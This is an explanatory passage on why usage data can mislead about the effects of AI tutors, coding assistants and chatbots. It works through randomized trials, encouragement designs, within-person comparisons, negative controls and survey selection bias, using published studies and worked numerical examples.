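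Only access to Medly was randomized, so the 0.33 is an intention-to-treat effect that includes students who were given Medly but barely opened it. It is also a gain over revising by other means, since students in the other group could use any resources except Medly, and some used other revision software.

Dropout is the main threat to this design. Of the 929 students randomly assigned, only 644 took the post-test, with 33.2% of the control group and 27.7% of the Medly group missing. Random assignment doesn't guarantee that the students who remained in each group were still comparable.

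To estimate how much the unequal dropout rates could matter, suppose every student who stayed in the control group would also have stayed with Medly. Then about 8% of the students who finished with Medly would have dropped out if they had been in the control group. In the worst case, these students are the top scorers. If scores are normally distributed, removing them would lower the Medly average by about 0.15 SD and leave an effect of 0.18 SD.

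Different kinds of students may also have left each group, which could cause bias even if the rates had been equal. If the missing Medly students would have scored 0.5 SD below those who stayed, while the missing control students would have matched those who stayed, the effect on everyone would be

0.33 − 0.277 × 0.5 = 0.19 SD

So moderate dropout bias would shrink the effect without eliminating it. There are other reasons for caution. Medly paid for the evaluation, and the test closely resembled what students practice on Medly. AI marked the answers, and the students' own teachers checked the marks, probably knowing who had used Medly.

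Harrison and colleagues argue for repeating short trials like this one, because an AI product may have changed by the time researchers publish a long one. But four weeks of revision on one topic can't show whether the gain lasts until the real exam.

In Medly's usage log, each extra question a student answered was associated with 0.18 more marks. The apparent effect also grew when the original evaluation kept only students who had answered more than 10, 20 or 30 questions. Harrison and colleagues rightly decline to treat either result as causal, since students chose how much to practice. They suggest that a future trial could randomize encouragement to use the tutor.

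When most people with access use the tool and hardly anyone else does, dividing the effect of access by the share of users gives a fairly precise estimate of the effect on users. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, about two-thirds of the students with access used AI. Access raised test scores by 0.27 SD, which implies a gain of 0.41 SD for those who used AI (p = 0.022). But use can be low even when researchers assign it. Hao (2025) reports that more than half of the students assigned to use ChatGPT for a course quiz in late 2023 didn't. Brief AI use lowered quiz scores among the students who complied, but that estimate doesn't apply to the majority who didn't.

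### Randomizing a prompt

Researchers often can't withhold the tool, for example because the university has promised it to everyone or students can get it elsewhere. In an encouragement design, everyone keeps access, and researchers randomize only who is prompted to use the tool.

Suppose the imaginary university opens its statistics tutor to all 1,000 students and emails a random half of them about it. Of the students who get the email, 50% use the tutor, compared with 40% of the others. Then 40% of the class would use the tutor with or without the email, 10% would use it only if they got the email, and 50% would never use it.

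Both halves contain about the same mix. The students who would use the tutor anyway do so in both halves, so they don't create any difference between the halves, however diligent they are. The students who never use it don't create one either. Only the 10% whom the email moves behave differently, so

difference in average scores = share moved × effect on those moved

Dividing both sides by the share moved gives the formula for an encouragement design:

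effect on those moved = effect of the prompt on scores / effect of the prompt on use

Suppose a random half of students get an email reminding them about the tutor, and the email raises the share who use it by 10 percentage points. If that half scores 0.01 SD higher on average, the effect of using the tutor is 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.10 SD. Economists call this a local average treatment effect. It describes students who used the tutor because of the reminder, whereas most accounts in a usage log belong to students who would have used it anyway.

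The difficulty is that 0.01 SD is a tiny difference to detect. With 500 students in each half, the difference in scores has a standard error of about 0.063 SD. Dividing by 0.10 multiplies the error by ten as well, so the 95% confidence interval for the effect is roughly 0.10 ± 1.2 SD. The next table shows how many students the university would need for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.10 SD at the usual significance level:

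| Share of students the prompt moves | Difference in average scores | Students needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 SD | 3,100 |
| 50% | 0.05 SD | 12,600 |
| 10% | 0.01 SD | 314,000 |

If a prompt leads a tenth as many people to use the tutor, the study needs a hundred times the sample. Adjusting for earlier grades would help, but if they explained half of the variation in scores, the study in the last row would still need 157,000 students.

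The formula also requires that the prompt affect scores only by getting people to use the tool. An email that reminds students of the exam date could raise scores among students who never open the tutor. *Let's Chat* (Meyer, Page and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbot messages to college students increased both their use of academic support, such as tutoring, and their final grades. Dividing the effect on grades by the effect on use would credit that support with any other effect the messages had on grades.

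The design also assumes that the email doesn't discourage anyone from using the tutor, and that students who get it don't pass it on to the other half.

### Prompts and guidance in Chile

Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, randomized a prompt of this kind in an econometrics course at a selective university in Chile. He had built a version of ChatGPT with material from ten earlier semesters, and university rules barred him from restricting access to it. Of the 303 students in the analysis, 101 were assigned to receive three emails about the tool in the last two days before the midterm.

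The emails raised reported use by 11 percentage points, from 51%. Midterm grades were 0.05 SD higher in the group with the emails, with a standard error of 0.12, so Gallegos found no detectable gain. By the formula, the effect on those moved is

0.053 / 0.112 = 0.47 SD

Gallegos reports an effect of 0.48 SD, with a standard error of 1.04. The interval runs from about −1.6 to 2.5 SD, so the tutor could have done great harm or great good. He takes the result to suggest that getting more students to use the tool isn't enough to produce measurable gains. That may be true, but the trial was much too small to tell. Even the increase in use was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that just includes zero.

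The emails probably also led some students who would have used the assistant anyway to use it more. Students in the email group reported 1.2 more uses each, on average. If the 11% who were new users accounted for all of these, each would have used the assistant about 11 times in two days, compared with 3.5 times for the average user in the control group. The formula wrongly counts any effect of existing users' extra use as part of the effect on new users. The extra use also came just before the exam, so the trial provides little evidence about using an assistant throughout the term.

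Before the final exam, Gallegos ran a second experiment that gave students guidance instead of a simple prompt. A new random draw assigned 140 of 289 students to receive three emails with instructions to paste into the assistant. One told the assistant to act as a tutor, withhold the final answer and ask diagnostic questions. Another asked it for five practice questions without solutions, which the student would answer one at a time.

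The guidance group's final exam grades were 0.22 SD higher (0.21 in the paper's abstract), with a confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. The business students' exam had both open and multiple-choice questions, and almost all of their gain came from the open questions.

The guidance also raised use by 11 points, so it's tempting to apply the formula again:

0.218 / 0.109 = 2.0 SD

This would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 98th percentile, which isn't believable. The division fails because the emails were meant to change how students used the assistant, including the 49% who would have used it without them. The whole class could benefit from the advice, but the formula attributes the entire gain to the 11% who were new users.

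Students could also follow the advice without this assistant. About 95% of the control group already used a general AI tool, and the instructions would work in any such tool. The course's coordinators sent the emails, which named topics to practice, such as the Gauss–Markov assumptions and logit models. Some students may have taken these topics as hints about the exam.

Gallegos instead divides the emails' 0.22 SD effect by the increase in exposure to the advice, which the emails raised by 58 percentage points. This gives an effect of 0.39 SD for students who saw the advice because of the emails. It measures the effect of the advice, not of the assistant itself. The 0.22 SD is still a fair estimate of the effect of sending the emails, though perhaps a low one, because 17% of the control group got the advice from classmates.

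An experiment on ASSISTments, an online math platform for schools, shows that the formula can exaggerate effects even when the prompt goes to teachers. A pop-up urged teachers who were new to the platform to look at the report on their students' first assignment. Among 330 teachers, the pop-up raised the share who looked at the report from 63% to 75%. On the next assignment, the average completion rate was 49% in the pop-up group and 41% in the control group. Dividing the 8-point difference in completion by the 12.5-point increase in report viewing gives an estimate that viewing one report raises completion by 64 percentage points. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 268 points, although completion can't rise by more than 100.

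Because the pop-up was assigned at random, this is decent evidence that it helped some teachers get more work out of their classes, but weak evidence of how much. It had no clear effect on how well students did on the next assignment. In the platform's ordinary usage data from the year before, students completed 63% of the work when teachers had looked at the report for that assignment and 31% when they hadn't. The experiment is too imprecise to show how much of this 32-point gap comes from more dedicated teachers reading more reports.

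### Comparing students with themselves

Without any randomization, researchers can at least stop comparing diligent students with less diligent ones. Suppose two students sit four tests each:

| | Tests with the tutor | Average | Tests without it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent student | 3 | 80 | 1 | 78 |
| Less diligent student | 1 | 62 | 3 | 60 |

Across all eight tests, the average score is 75.5 with the tutor and 64.5 without it, a gap of 11 points. But each student scores only 2 points higher with the tutor. The other 9 points come from the diligent student using it more often.

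A fixed-effects regression makes this comparison for a whole class:

score = student's baseline + test's difficulty + T × use + everything else

A fixed-effects model gives each student a separate baseline, which accounts for whatever stays the same about her from test to test, including traits that nobody measured. When use is recorded as yes or no, the estimate of the tutor's effect comes only from students who used it for some tests and not for others.

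*The Impact of the Addition of an AI Tutor on Learning* (2026) reports between-student and within-student comparisons for an introductory economics course at the University of Waikato in New Zealand. Students could use four custom chatbots, one for each of the course's tests. Users had better overall results than non-users, and frequent users did better than occasional ones. When each student served as their own control, more use was also associated with better test results.

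The within-student result is more persuasive because stable differences in diligence or ability between students can't explain it. The conference published only an abstract, without coefficients, so it's unclear how much of the gap between students remained when each student was compared with themselves. The study describes its findings as associations rather than effects.

This design randomizes nothing, so it works only if a student's reasons for using the tutor on one test and not another are unrelated to how well she would have done anyway. That assumption fails if students use the tutor more before important exams. Suppose a student usually studies for 4 hours before a test, but studies for 10 hours before the one that decides whether she passes, and uses the tutor only then. If the 6 extra hours raise her score by 5 points, the regression includes all 5 in its estimate of the tutor's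 effect. Her baseline doesn't correct for this, because it reflects her usual effort.

Bad luck can have a similar effect. A student who normally scores 65 gets an unlucky 55 on the second test, worries and starts using the tutor. On the third test she scores 65 again, so she appears to have gained 10 points from the tutor even if it taught her nothing. On the other hand, if she uses the tutor only for topics she finds hard, her scores will be lower when she uses it.

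Temple University (2026) describes Joshua Mask's study of 32 honors students who used Macmillan Learning's AI tutor over 11 homework assignments. Students who used more AI hints made more attempts per question but didn't get higher homework, exam or course scores. They may have used more hints and made more attempts because they found the questions harder, so this doesn't show that the hints were useless. The sample was also too small to detect a modest benefit.

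Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, studied 309 students who worked with an AI tutor in a cybersecurity course. On the most advanced material, students who steered the conversation with specific questions completed 14.3% more of the challenges than those who mainly sent the tutor their code and errors. But the second kind of conversation tended to begin with a confused student. Comparing the same student's conversations wouldn't isolate the effect of asking better questions either, because a student can be confused about one challenge and confident about the next.

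A within-student comparison is stronger if the course determines when help is available. *Verified, not generated* (2026) examines a university course that provided expert-checked AI study materials for only one of its two parts. It compares the difference between each student's marks on the two parts with the same difference in a cohort that had no materials. By this comparison, marks were 2.34 higher on the part with materials, or 0.33 SD (p = 0.013).

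But marks in that part rose by only 0.73, while marks in the part without materials fell by 1.61. The study interprets this as protection from a decline. If the exam for the part without materials was harder that year, more than two-thirds of the estimated benefit would disappear.

### Estimating the effect of one session

With records of individual answers, researchers can study much shorter periods. Vanacore, Groot and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring*, did this for Eedi, a math platform where students could open a text chat with a human tutor whenever they got stuck. The median chat lasted 4.2 minutes. The researchers also propose their method for AI tutors.

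They compared 5,163 problem attempts in which students got tutoring with 91,449 attempts at the same problems by students who never got any. A neural network used each student's earlier answers to estimate what she knew just before the attempt. A causal forest, which combines many decision trees to estimate how an effect varies between cases, then predicted two things from this history: how likely the student was to get tutoring, and how likely she was to answer the next problem correctly. The estimate comes from what these predictions miss:

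actual result − predicted result = effect × (tutoring − predicted chance of tutoring)

Tutoring is coded as 1 if the student got it and 0 if she didn't. The estimated effect is positive if students do better than predicted when they get tutoring that their history did not predict.

Tutoring raised students' chance of getting the next problem right by 4.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.5) and their chance of getting the first problem on the next skill right by 2.7 points. When the comparison group also included students who had been tutored some time earlier, the 4.0-point estimate fell to 2.2 points.

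The method accounts for what students knew much better than last year's grade would. It still assumes that whether students with the same answer history ask for help is effectively random. But that decision may also depend on whether a student understands the current question, which her earlier answers only partly show. A sensitivity analysis suggested that a hidden confounder would need to be at least three times as strong as the best measured predictors to eliminate the effect. Momentary confusion might be a strong confounder, though it would usually make tutoring look less effective than it is.

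Vanacore and colleagues also estimate that the effects of single sessions range from −21 to +20 points, and conclude that some sessions were highly effective and others counterproductive. That conclusion is too strong, because nobody observed what would have happened without a given session. The estimates are predictions for students with similar histories, and the most extreme ones are probably due in large part to estimation error.

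*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, reports a randomized trial on the same platform. Students who got a human tutor scored 8.3 points lower on a test of knowledge transfer than students who had needed no help, but 4.6 points higher (−0.7 to 9.7) than students who got a fixed written hint instead. The first result makes tutoring look harmful because it compares students who were stuck with students who weren't. The second is close to the causal-forest estimates, but its interval is wide and the alternative to tutoring was different.

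The comparison group matters just as much in usage data. In *Would a Short Explanation Immediately Help?*, Zhang, Worden and colleagues studied students on ASSISTments who had got a problem wrong, and adjusted for detailed estimates of what they knew. Students who opened an explanation were 18.5 points less likely to get the next problem right than similar students who sought no help, but just as likely as similar students who asked only for the answer (a difference of 0.0 points).

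If the explanation was very harmful and exactly as good as seeing the answer, then seeing the answer must have been very harmful too. A simpler possibility is that many students who sought no help had made a careless slip and didn't need any. Zhang and colleagues' sensitivity analysis indicated that the 18.5-point loss was robust to unobserved confounding, but they acknowledge that students who rush through assignments by clicking for help may account for some of the loss.

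Students who spent longer on the explanation scored 4.8 points higher than those who saw only the answer. Reading carefully may have helped them, but selecting students by time spent also selects those who were trying harder.

### Is the next answer a good measure of learning?

Studies of single sessions use the student's next answer as their outcome because it comes within minutes, before much else can affect it. In the Eedi data, a session's estimated effects on the next problem and on the next skill had a correlation of 0.46, so one accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Both outcomes come soon after the chat, and Vanacore and colleagues did not measure long-term learning.

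In a Tennessee experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues with more than 6,000 middle school students, one version of the practice software required students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. This requirement raised the share who did so on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but produced no clear gain on a test about a week later.

The experiment also assigned an AI tutor at random. After a mistake, students with the tutor were more likely to get their next attempt right, but their largest gain on the later test was only about 3 points. A correct next answer can therefore show that help solved the immediate problem, but it is much weaker evidence of what the student will remember.

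### Testing an outcome the tool cannot affect

Researchers can check any of these non-randomized designs with a negative control, an outcome that the tool can't have changed. If use appears to improve that outcome, the method is picking up differences between users and non-users. Khan Academy's researchers used reading scores this way.

For an optional tutor, grades earned before its launch are a natural choice. At the imaginary university, users were 0.20 SD ahead on the statistics exam after adjustment for school grades. Suppose all the students had also sat a math exam the week before the tutor became available. The analyst runs the same regression with that exam as the outcome:

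| Outcome | Gap between users and non-users, adjusted for school grades |
|---|---|
| Math exam before launch | 0.10 SD |
| Statistics exam after launch | 0.20 SD |

The tutor didn't exist when students sat the math exam, so the 0.10 SD must be a head start that school grades missed, apart from chance. If users had the same head start in statistics, the tutor's effect is

0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 SD

The subtraction works only if a student's head start from diligence is the same on both exams. Diligence might matter more for one exam than the other, and a student who became more diligent after the launch would have a larger head start by the second exam.

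Passing a negative-control test is weaker evidence than failing one. With 1,000 students, the estimate of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.06 and a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.22. An analyst who checks only for statistical significance would report no problem, even though half of the estimated effect is bias. It would be better to report the interval and check whether it excludes a bias large enough to matter.

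The analyst could also control for the math exam, which would probably improve the main estimate. But the exam could then no longer serve as an independent check, so the analyst would need another outcome for that. Results in other courses are less suitable, because a tutor that saves time in one course can free up time for the rest. The Waikato study found weak evidence that tutor use affected performance in other courses, and suggests that some students may have shifted their study time. But if users do better in other courses, a general rise in diligence could also explain it.

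Vanacore and colleagues ran a negative control on the Eedi data. They estimated the "effect" of tutoring on a problem that students had answered three problems before the chat began. It was −1.67 points (−3.10 to −0.24), so the tutored students were already doing slightly worse than the adjustment allowed for. If the same deficit carried over to the problem after the chat, the effect of tutoring would be

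4.01 + 1.67 = 5.7 points

instead of 4.0. The researchers call the control result nonsignificant because it no longer passes the threshold after a correction for multiple tests. Such corrections guard against false alarms, but in a test for bias they also make real bias easier to miss. Vanacore and colleagues do acknowledge that their main estimate may be too low.

The earlier problem also seems to be part of the answer history that the analysis adjusted for, which would make the control easier to pass. Performance on earlier problems can't reveal a burst of effort that starts when a student decides to ask for help, and that effort would make the tutoring look better than it is.

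## Do usage data show that AI assistants make people more productive?

Usage data alone don't show that AI assistants make people more productive, because employees choose whether to use one and the most productive employees may start first. Better-designed studies make it likely that AI now raises programmers' output, though their estimates of the increase differ. Letting people choose usually makes an assistant look more useful than it is, but in one recent trial it probably made the benefit look smaller than it was.

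### How choice enters workplace data

Suppose an insurance company offers an assistant to 100 claims handlers. The 40 who choose to use it were already settling 12 claims a day each, and the other 60 were settling 8 each. Even if the assistant has no effect, its users will settle 50% more claims per person than non-users.

Handlers also choose which claims to use the assistant for. A handler who needs 20 minutes for a simple claim and 60 for a complicated one might use it only for the simple ones. Claims logged with the assistant would then take a third as long as those without it, even if it saved her no time. If she used it only for the complicated claims, it would appear to triple the time she needs per claim.

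Then some people stop using it. Suppose 200 people sign up, all with the same number of conversations. Half of them do work that suits the assistant and get what they want 70% of the time, while the others succeed 50% of the time. Six months later, 70 of the people with suitable work are still using it, but only 30 of the others. These experienced users succeed in

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64%

of their conversations, against 60% for a new intake of the same kind. They look more skilled, although nobody has improved.

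Finally, people choose whether to answer a survey. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees save 5 hours a week with the assistant and the other 900 save half an hour, for an average of 0.95 hours. If half of the big savers and a tenth of the rest reply, the average answer is 2.1 hours, even if everyone answers truthfully.

### Do experienced users of Claude succeed more often?

In the March edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use its assistant Claude, Anthropic (2026) drew on a million conversations from one week in February. It compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The longer-standing users had a higher success rate under each set of controls:

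| Adjusted for | Lead of longer-standing users, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 5 |
| The specific task | About 3 |
| The task, model, type of use and country | About 4 |

Researchers can adjust for the task by comparing only conversations about the same kind of work, such as valuing particular companies. This removes much of the bias from people bringing different work to Claude, though one user's valuation may still be much easier than another's.

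Anthropic's controls don't remove the bias from people leaving. The 200 people in the example above also produce a lead of 4 points, without any learning. Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may differ from later ones, that those who stayed may be those who were getting good results, and that its data don't include people who have stopped using Claude. It still emphasizes that the pattern is consistent with people learning by doing, and argues that its controls rule out simple versions of the alternative. They rule out the simplest, a different mix of tasks, but no control can make a user who gave up in October appear in a February sample.

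The sample also consists of conversations, so someone who uses Claude fifty times a week is far more likely to appear in it than someone who uses it once. Claude's rating of whether a conversation succeeded is a rough measure. Claude may detect success more easily when the request is clear, and people who have used Claude longer may write clearer requests.

Everyone in this comparison used Claude, so even if they got better at using it, the comparison can't measure whether they got more done than they would have without it.

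### Time saved, according to customers

OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which users of the business version of ChatGPT said it saved them 40 to 60 minutes per active day. The Decoder points out that all the companies were paying customers of OpenAI. An active day is one on which the worker uses ChatGPT, so someone who saves 50 minutes on each of two active days saves an average of 20 minutes a day over a five-day week.

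OpenAI also matched the survey answers to usage data. Workers who used ChatGPT for about seven types of task reported saving five times as much time as those who used it for about four. Workers who said they saved more than 10 hours a week used eight times as many credits (a measure of usage) as those who said they saved none. OpenAI concludes that the benefits "scale directly with depth of use."

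This compares heavy users with light users, and the discussion of it doesn't mention any adjustment for people's jobs, the response rate or possible selection. A data analyst whose work suits ChatGPT will use it often and save a lot of time. If a colleague who spends her day visiting clients tripled her use, she wouldn't necessarily save as much as the analyst. Workers who already believe ChatGPT saves them time also have a reason to use it more.

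A survey of the general population avoids one of these problems by including people who don't use AI. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large one, which covered 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Among workers, 55% did not use AI regularly for their jobs, and 33% used it at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9% who reported saving at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved, so a survey of enthusiastic users could greatly overstate how much time the average worker saves. Reported savings also rose steeply with education, income and seniority, so the workers who reported saving the most differ from the rest in ways that affect productivity with or without AI.

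When people choose whether to answer a survey, the sample can become very narrow. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. METR acknowledges that selection may have significantly affected the results. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. The gap may arise because people use AI for tasks that it makes very quick but that they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an unneeded dashboard. METR also examined seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

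### Busy engineers and busy weeks

Programming has better data, because companies keep a record of every change to their code. The usual measure of output is the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they are merged into the main code.

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where all three work. In early 2026 the company offered its engineers two coding agents that run from the command line, Claude Code and its own Copilot CLI. Engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created none and, once they had tried it, 31% higher odds of continuing to use it. So the engineers who were already busiest were overrepresented among those who tried the tool, and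 more so among those who kept using it.

The researchers therefore compared the output of engineers who used either tool in the first full week of January with a synthetic control, a forecast of what those engineers would have merged without the tools. To make the forecast, they fitted a statistical model to 15 months of data on how the adopters' daily output had moved with that of engineers who never used the tools. They then used the never-users' output after January to predict the adopters' output. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (95% credible interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

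This method accounts for the possibility that adopters were always more productive, and for holidays and deadlines that affect everyone, but not for changes that affect only the adopters, such as a big product launch on their teams. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October, and found no effect (−1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%).

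The choice of comparison group could still inflate the result. An engineer who moved from coding to planning in February would merge less code and have little reason to try a coding agent, so she would be more likely to count as a never-user. This resembles immortal time bias, because later events decide who is in the comparison group. The October check couldn't detect this problem, since the study only included engineers who were still merging code shortly before the rollout.

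The 24% is an estimate of what the command-line agents added for early adopters. Both groups already had other AI tools, so the effect of AI as a whole could be larger.

Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, compared engineers with themselves, using 43 weeks of data from 16,223 Microsoft engineers. They asked whether heavy users simply differ from other engineers, and whether weeks of heavy use are simply busy weeks. They adjusted for each engineer's usual output, the calendar week, and time spent coding and in the browser. In the weeks when engineers used Copilot most, they completed 40.5% more pull requests than in weeks when they didn't use it.

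Even so, the kind of work can vary from week to week. An engineer who spends a week hunting for an obscure bug may code for many hours, finish nothing and find little use for Copilot. Heilman and colleagues tested for shifts toward easier types of task, but two bugs of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found a similar pattern with the command-line agents, with 15% more merged pull requests in weeks with three days of use and 50% more in weeks with five or more. They treat this as only an association because weeks of heavy use may contain lighter tasks.

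### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks what happened, using the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

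Early adopters had been nearly two standard deviations more productive than other developers even before adopting AI, so comparing users with non-users would have been almost worthless. He and colleagues instead used difference-in-differences, comparing changes in adopters' productivity with changes among developers whose AI use stayed the same. This method works better when people start at different times, because the estimate then doesn't depend on a single month in which many other things may have changed.

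The answer still depends on how strictly the comparison allows for changes across the company:

| How the analysis allows for company-wide changes | Average increase in pull requests after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| One shift after the June 2025 target | 42% |
| A separate adjustment for every month | 22% |
| Comparison only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, two methods | 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual threshold |

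He and colleagues argue that the lowest figures are too low because those methods treat the steep rise in early 2026 as a general time trend, when some of it may have come from developers getting more out of AI.

Their preferred estimate is a gain of 46% at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Starting to use AI accounts for a gain of only 12%. The remaining factor of 1.46 / 1.12 = 1.3 depends on a correlation between how much AI-written code a developer had already accumulated and how many pull requests she produced next. Productive developers accumulate more code of every kind, so this part is much less secure, as the researchers acknowledge. However, in an analysis that didn't use the amount of AI code, output was 32% higher three months after adoption and 41% higher after nine, which makes a gain of more than 12% plausible.

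Comparing developers by how heavily they used AI gives even weaker evidence. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but the researchers sorted developers by how much they used AI after adopting it. A developer who got an exciting new project and worked very hard on it would end up among the heavy users whether or not AI helped her. He et al. therefore treat these results as descriptive.

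Developers knew that the company was counting pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which is decent evidence that they didn't split their work to raise the count. However, AI can write more lines than a job needs, and nobody measured how useful the extra code was.

The newest claim of this kind comes from Anthropic's study of its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reports that the company was producing more code per person and closing more sales per representative as AI agents spread through it. The researchers also followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. But employees may adopt a tool when they move to work that suits it, and they also gain experience over the same months.

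### What happened when researchers took AI away

Randomized trials have also found gains. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarizes three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers. AI assistance increased the number of completed tasks by 26%, and less experienced developers gained more. But Murphy-Hill and colleagues describe the results of field experiments as split, since others found no significant change in merged pull requests. Most of the experiments tested tools from 2024 or earlier, which were much weaker than today's agents.

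METR's trial from early 2025 is the best-known negative result. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%.

In the trial, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developer would believe that AI had cut the time by 20%, from 149 minutes (119 / 0.8). The trial is too old to show whether current agents help, but it is still a strong reason to distrust reports of time saved. METR's staff, who know the result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in its 2026 survey.

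METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (−38% to +9%) and 4% less for the 47 new developers (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

METR considers these estimates unreliable because too many developers avoided working without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more of them. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

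To see the effect of this, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on eight of them and by 80% on the other two. Over all ten tasks it saves

8 × 0.5 + 2 × 8 = 20 hours

out of 100, or 20%. If she withholds the two tasks where AI helps most, the trial measures a saving of only 5%. Random assignment gives a fair answer for the tasks she submits, but they are the ones where AI matters least.

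Other behavior could also have distorted the comparison between the submitted tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the longest tasks when they can't use AI, the remaining tasks without AI are shorter, which makes working without AI look faster than it is. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble recording how long each task took.

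METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time saved. This is reasonable, but it assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and the developers studied in 2025 were wrong about whether it sped them up at all. Still, a task that takes 2 hours instead of 20 is hard to misjudge, and METR believes developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

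Enthusiasm for AI can bias usage logs and trials in opposite directions. Developers who benefit a lot from AI use it constantly and account for much of the activity in a log, but they may decline a trial that would make them work without it. Such a trial could find a small effect even if AI greatly helps the people who declined to take part.

### Would everyone else gain as much?

Even a perfect estimate of how much users benefit doesn't tell a company what would happen if it gave the tool to everyone. Suppose 40 of 100 engineers have adopted an assistant and become 20% more productive, while the other 60 would gain only 5% from it. If all 100 were equally productive to begin with, universal use would raise total output by

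0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%

but 8 of those 11 points have already arrived. The company should base its decision about the other 60 licences on the 5%, which no usage log contains.

People who haven't adopted a tool could also gain more from it than those who have. At Microsoft, junior engineers had 13% to 14% lower odds of trying Copilot CLI than mid-level ones, yet less experienced developers gained the most in the experiments by Cui and colleagues. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found a similar pattern in customer support when they studied the staggered rollout of an AI assistant to 5,172 agents. Novices became 34% more productive, while the most experienced agents gained almost nothing. But He and colleagues found no clear gain on code from before 2022 at the company they studied, so engineers who maintain old systems may have had good reasons to ignore the tools.

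Universal use also affects colleagues. At that company, pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, as automated reviewers took over much of the work. Developers who used AI and those who didn't shared this burden, so comparing the two groups can't measure it. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring, but that measure wouldn't reveal slower damage, such as code that nobody understands. Wilmers and colleagues likewise describe human attention as the bottleneck at Anthropic, where even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

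This may be one reason why large savings for individual users can coexist with little change in whole companies. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. Simple arithmetic explains some of the contrast with OpenAI's survey. Saving 50 minutes is about 10% of an eight-hour day, but if a quarter of the staff do so on two days a week, the firm saves

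0.25 × 0.4 × 10% = 1%

of its working time, which an executive could easily miss. Much of the period also predates capable agents. And the firms that use AI were already younger and more productive than the others, so comparing them with firms that don't would bring back the problem of the head start.

A company that still has teams without the tool could randomly choose which of them get it first, then compare the output of whole teams, counting the time spent on review and including people who never open the tool. In many places it may already be too late to do this for coding. Only 36 developers in He and colleagues' data were still working without AI after the last model release they studied, and METR had trouble getting people to do so even for pay. Companies could still randomize who gets a new agent or a larger budget for running it, which would at least show whether the next upgrade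 is worth the money.

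## Do usage data show that chatbots improve or harm wellbeing?

Usage data alone can't show whether chatbots improve or harm wellbeing, because people's mood influences when they start using a chatbot, how much they use it and when they stop. People usually look for help when they feel bad, and many would have felt better a month later anyway. Those who don't benefit from the chatbot tend to stop using it, and then nobody records how they are doing. Randomized trials handle these problems much better, but few exist so far, and their results depend heavily on what the control group received.

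### Starting at a low point

Many of these studies measure depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire about the past two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 27, and higher scores mean worse symptoms.

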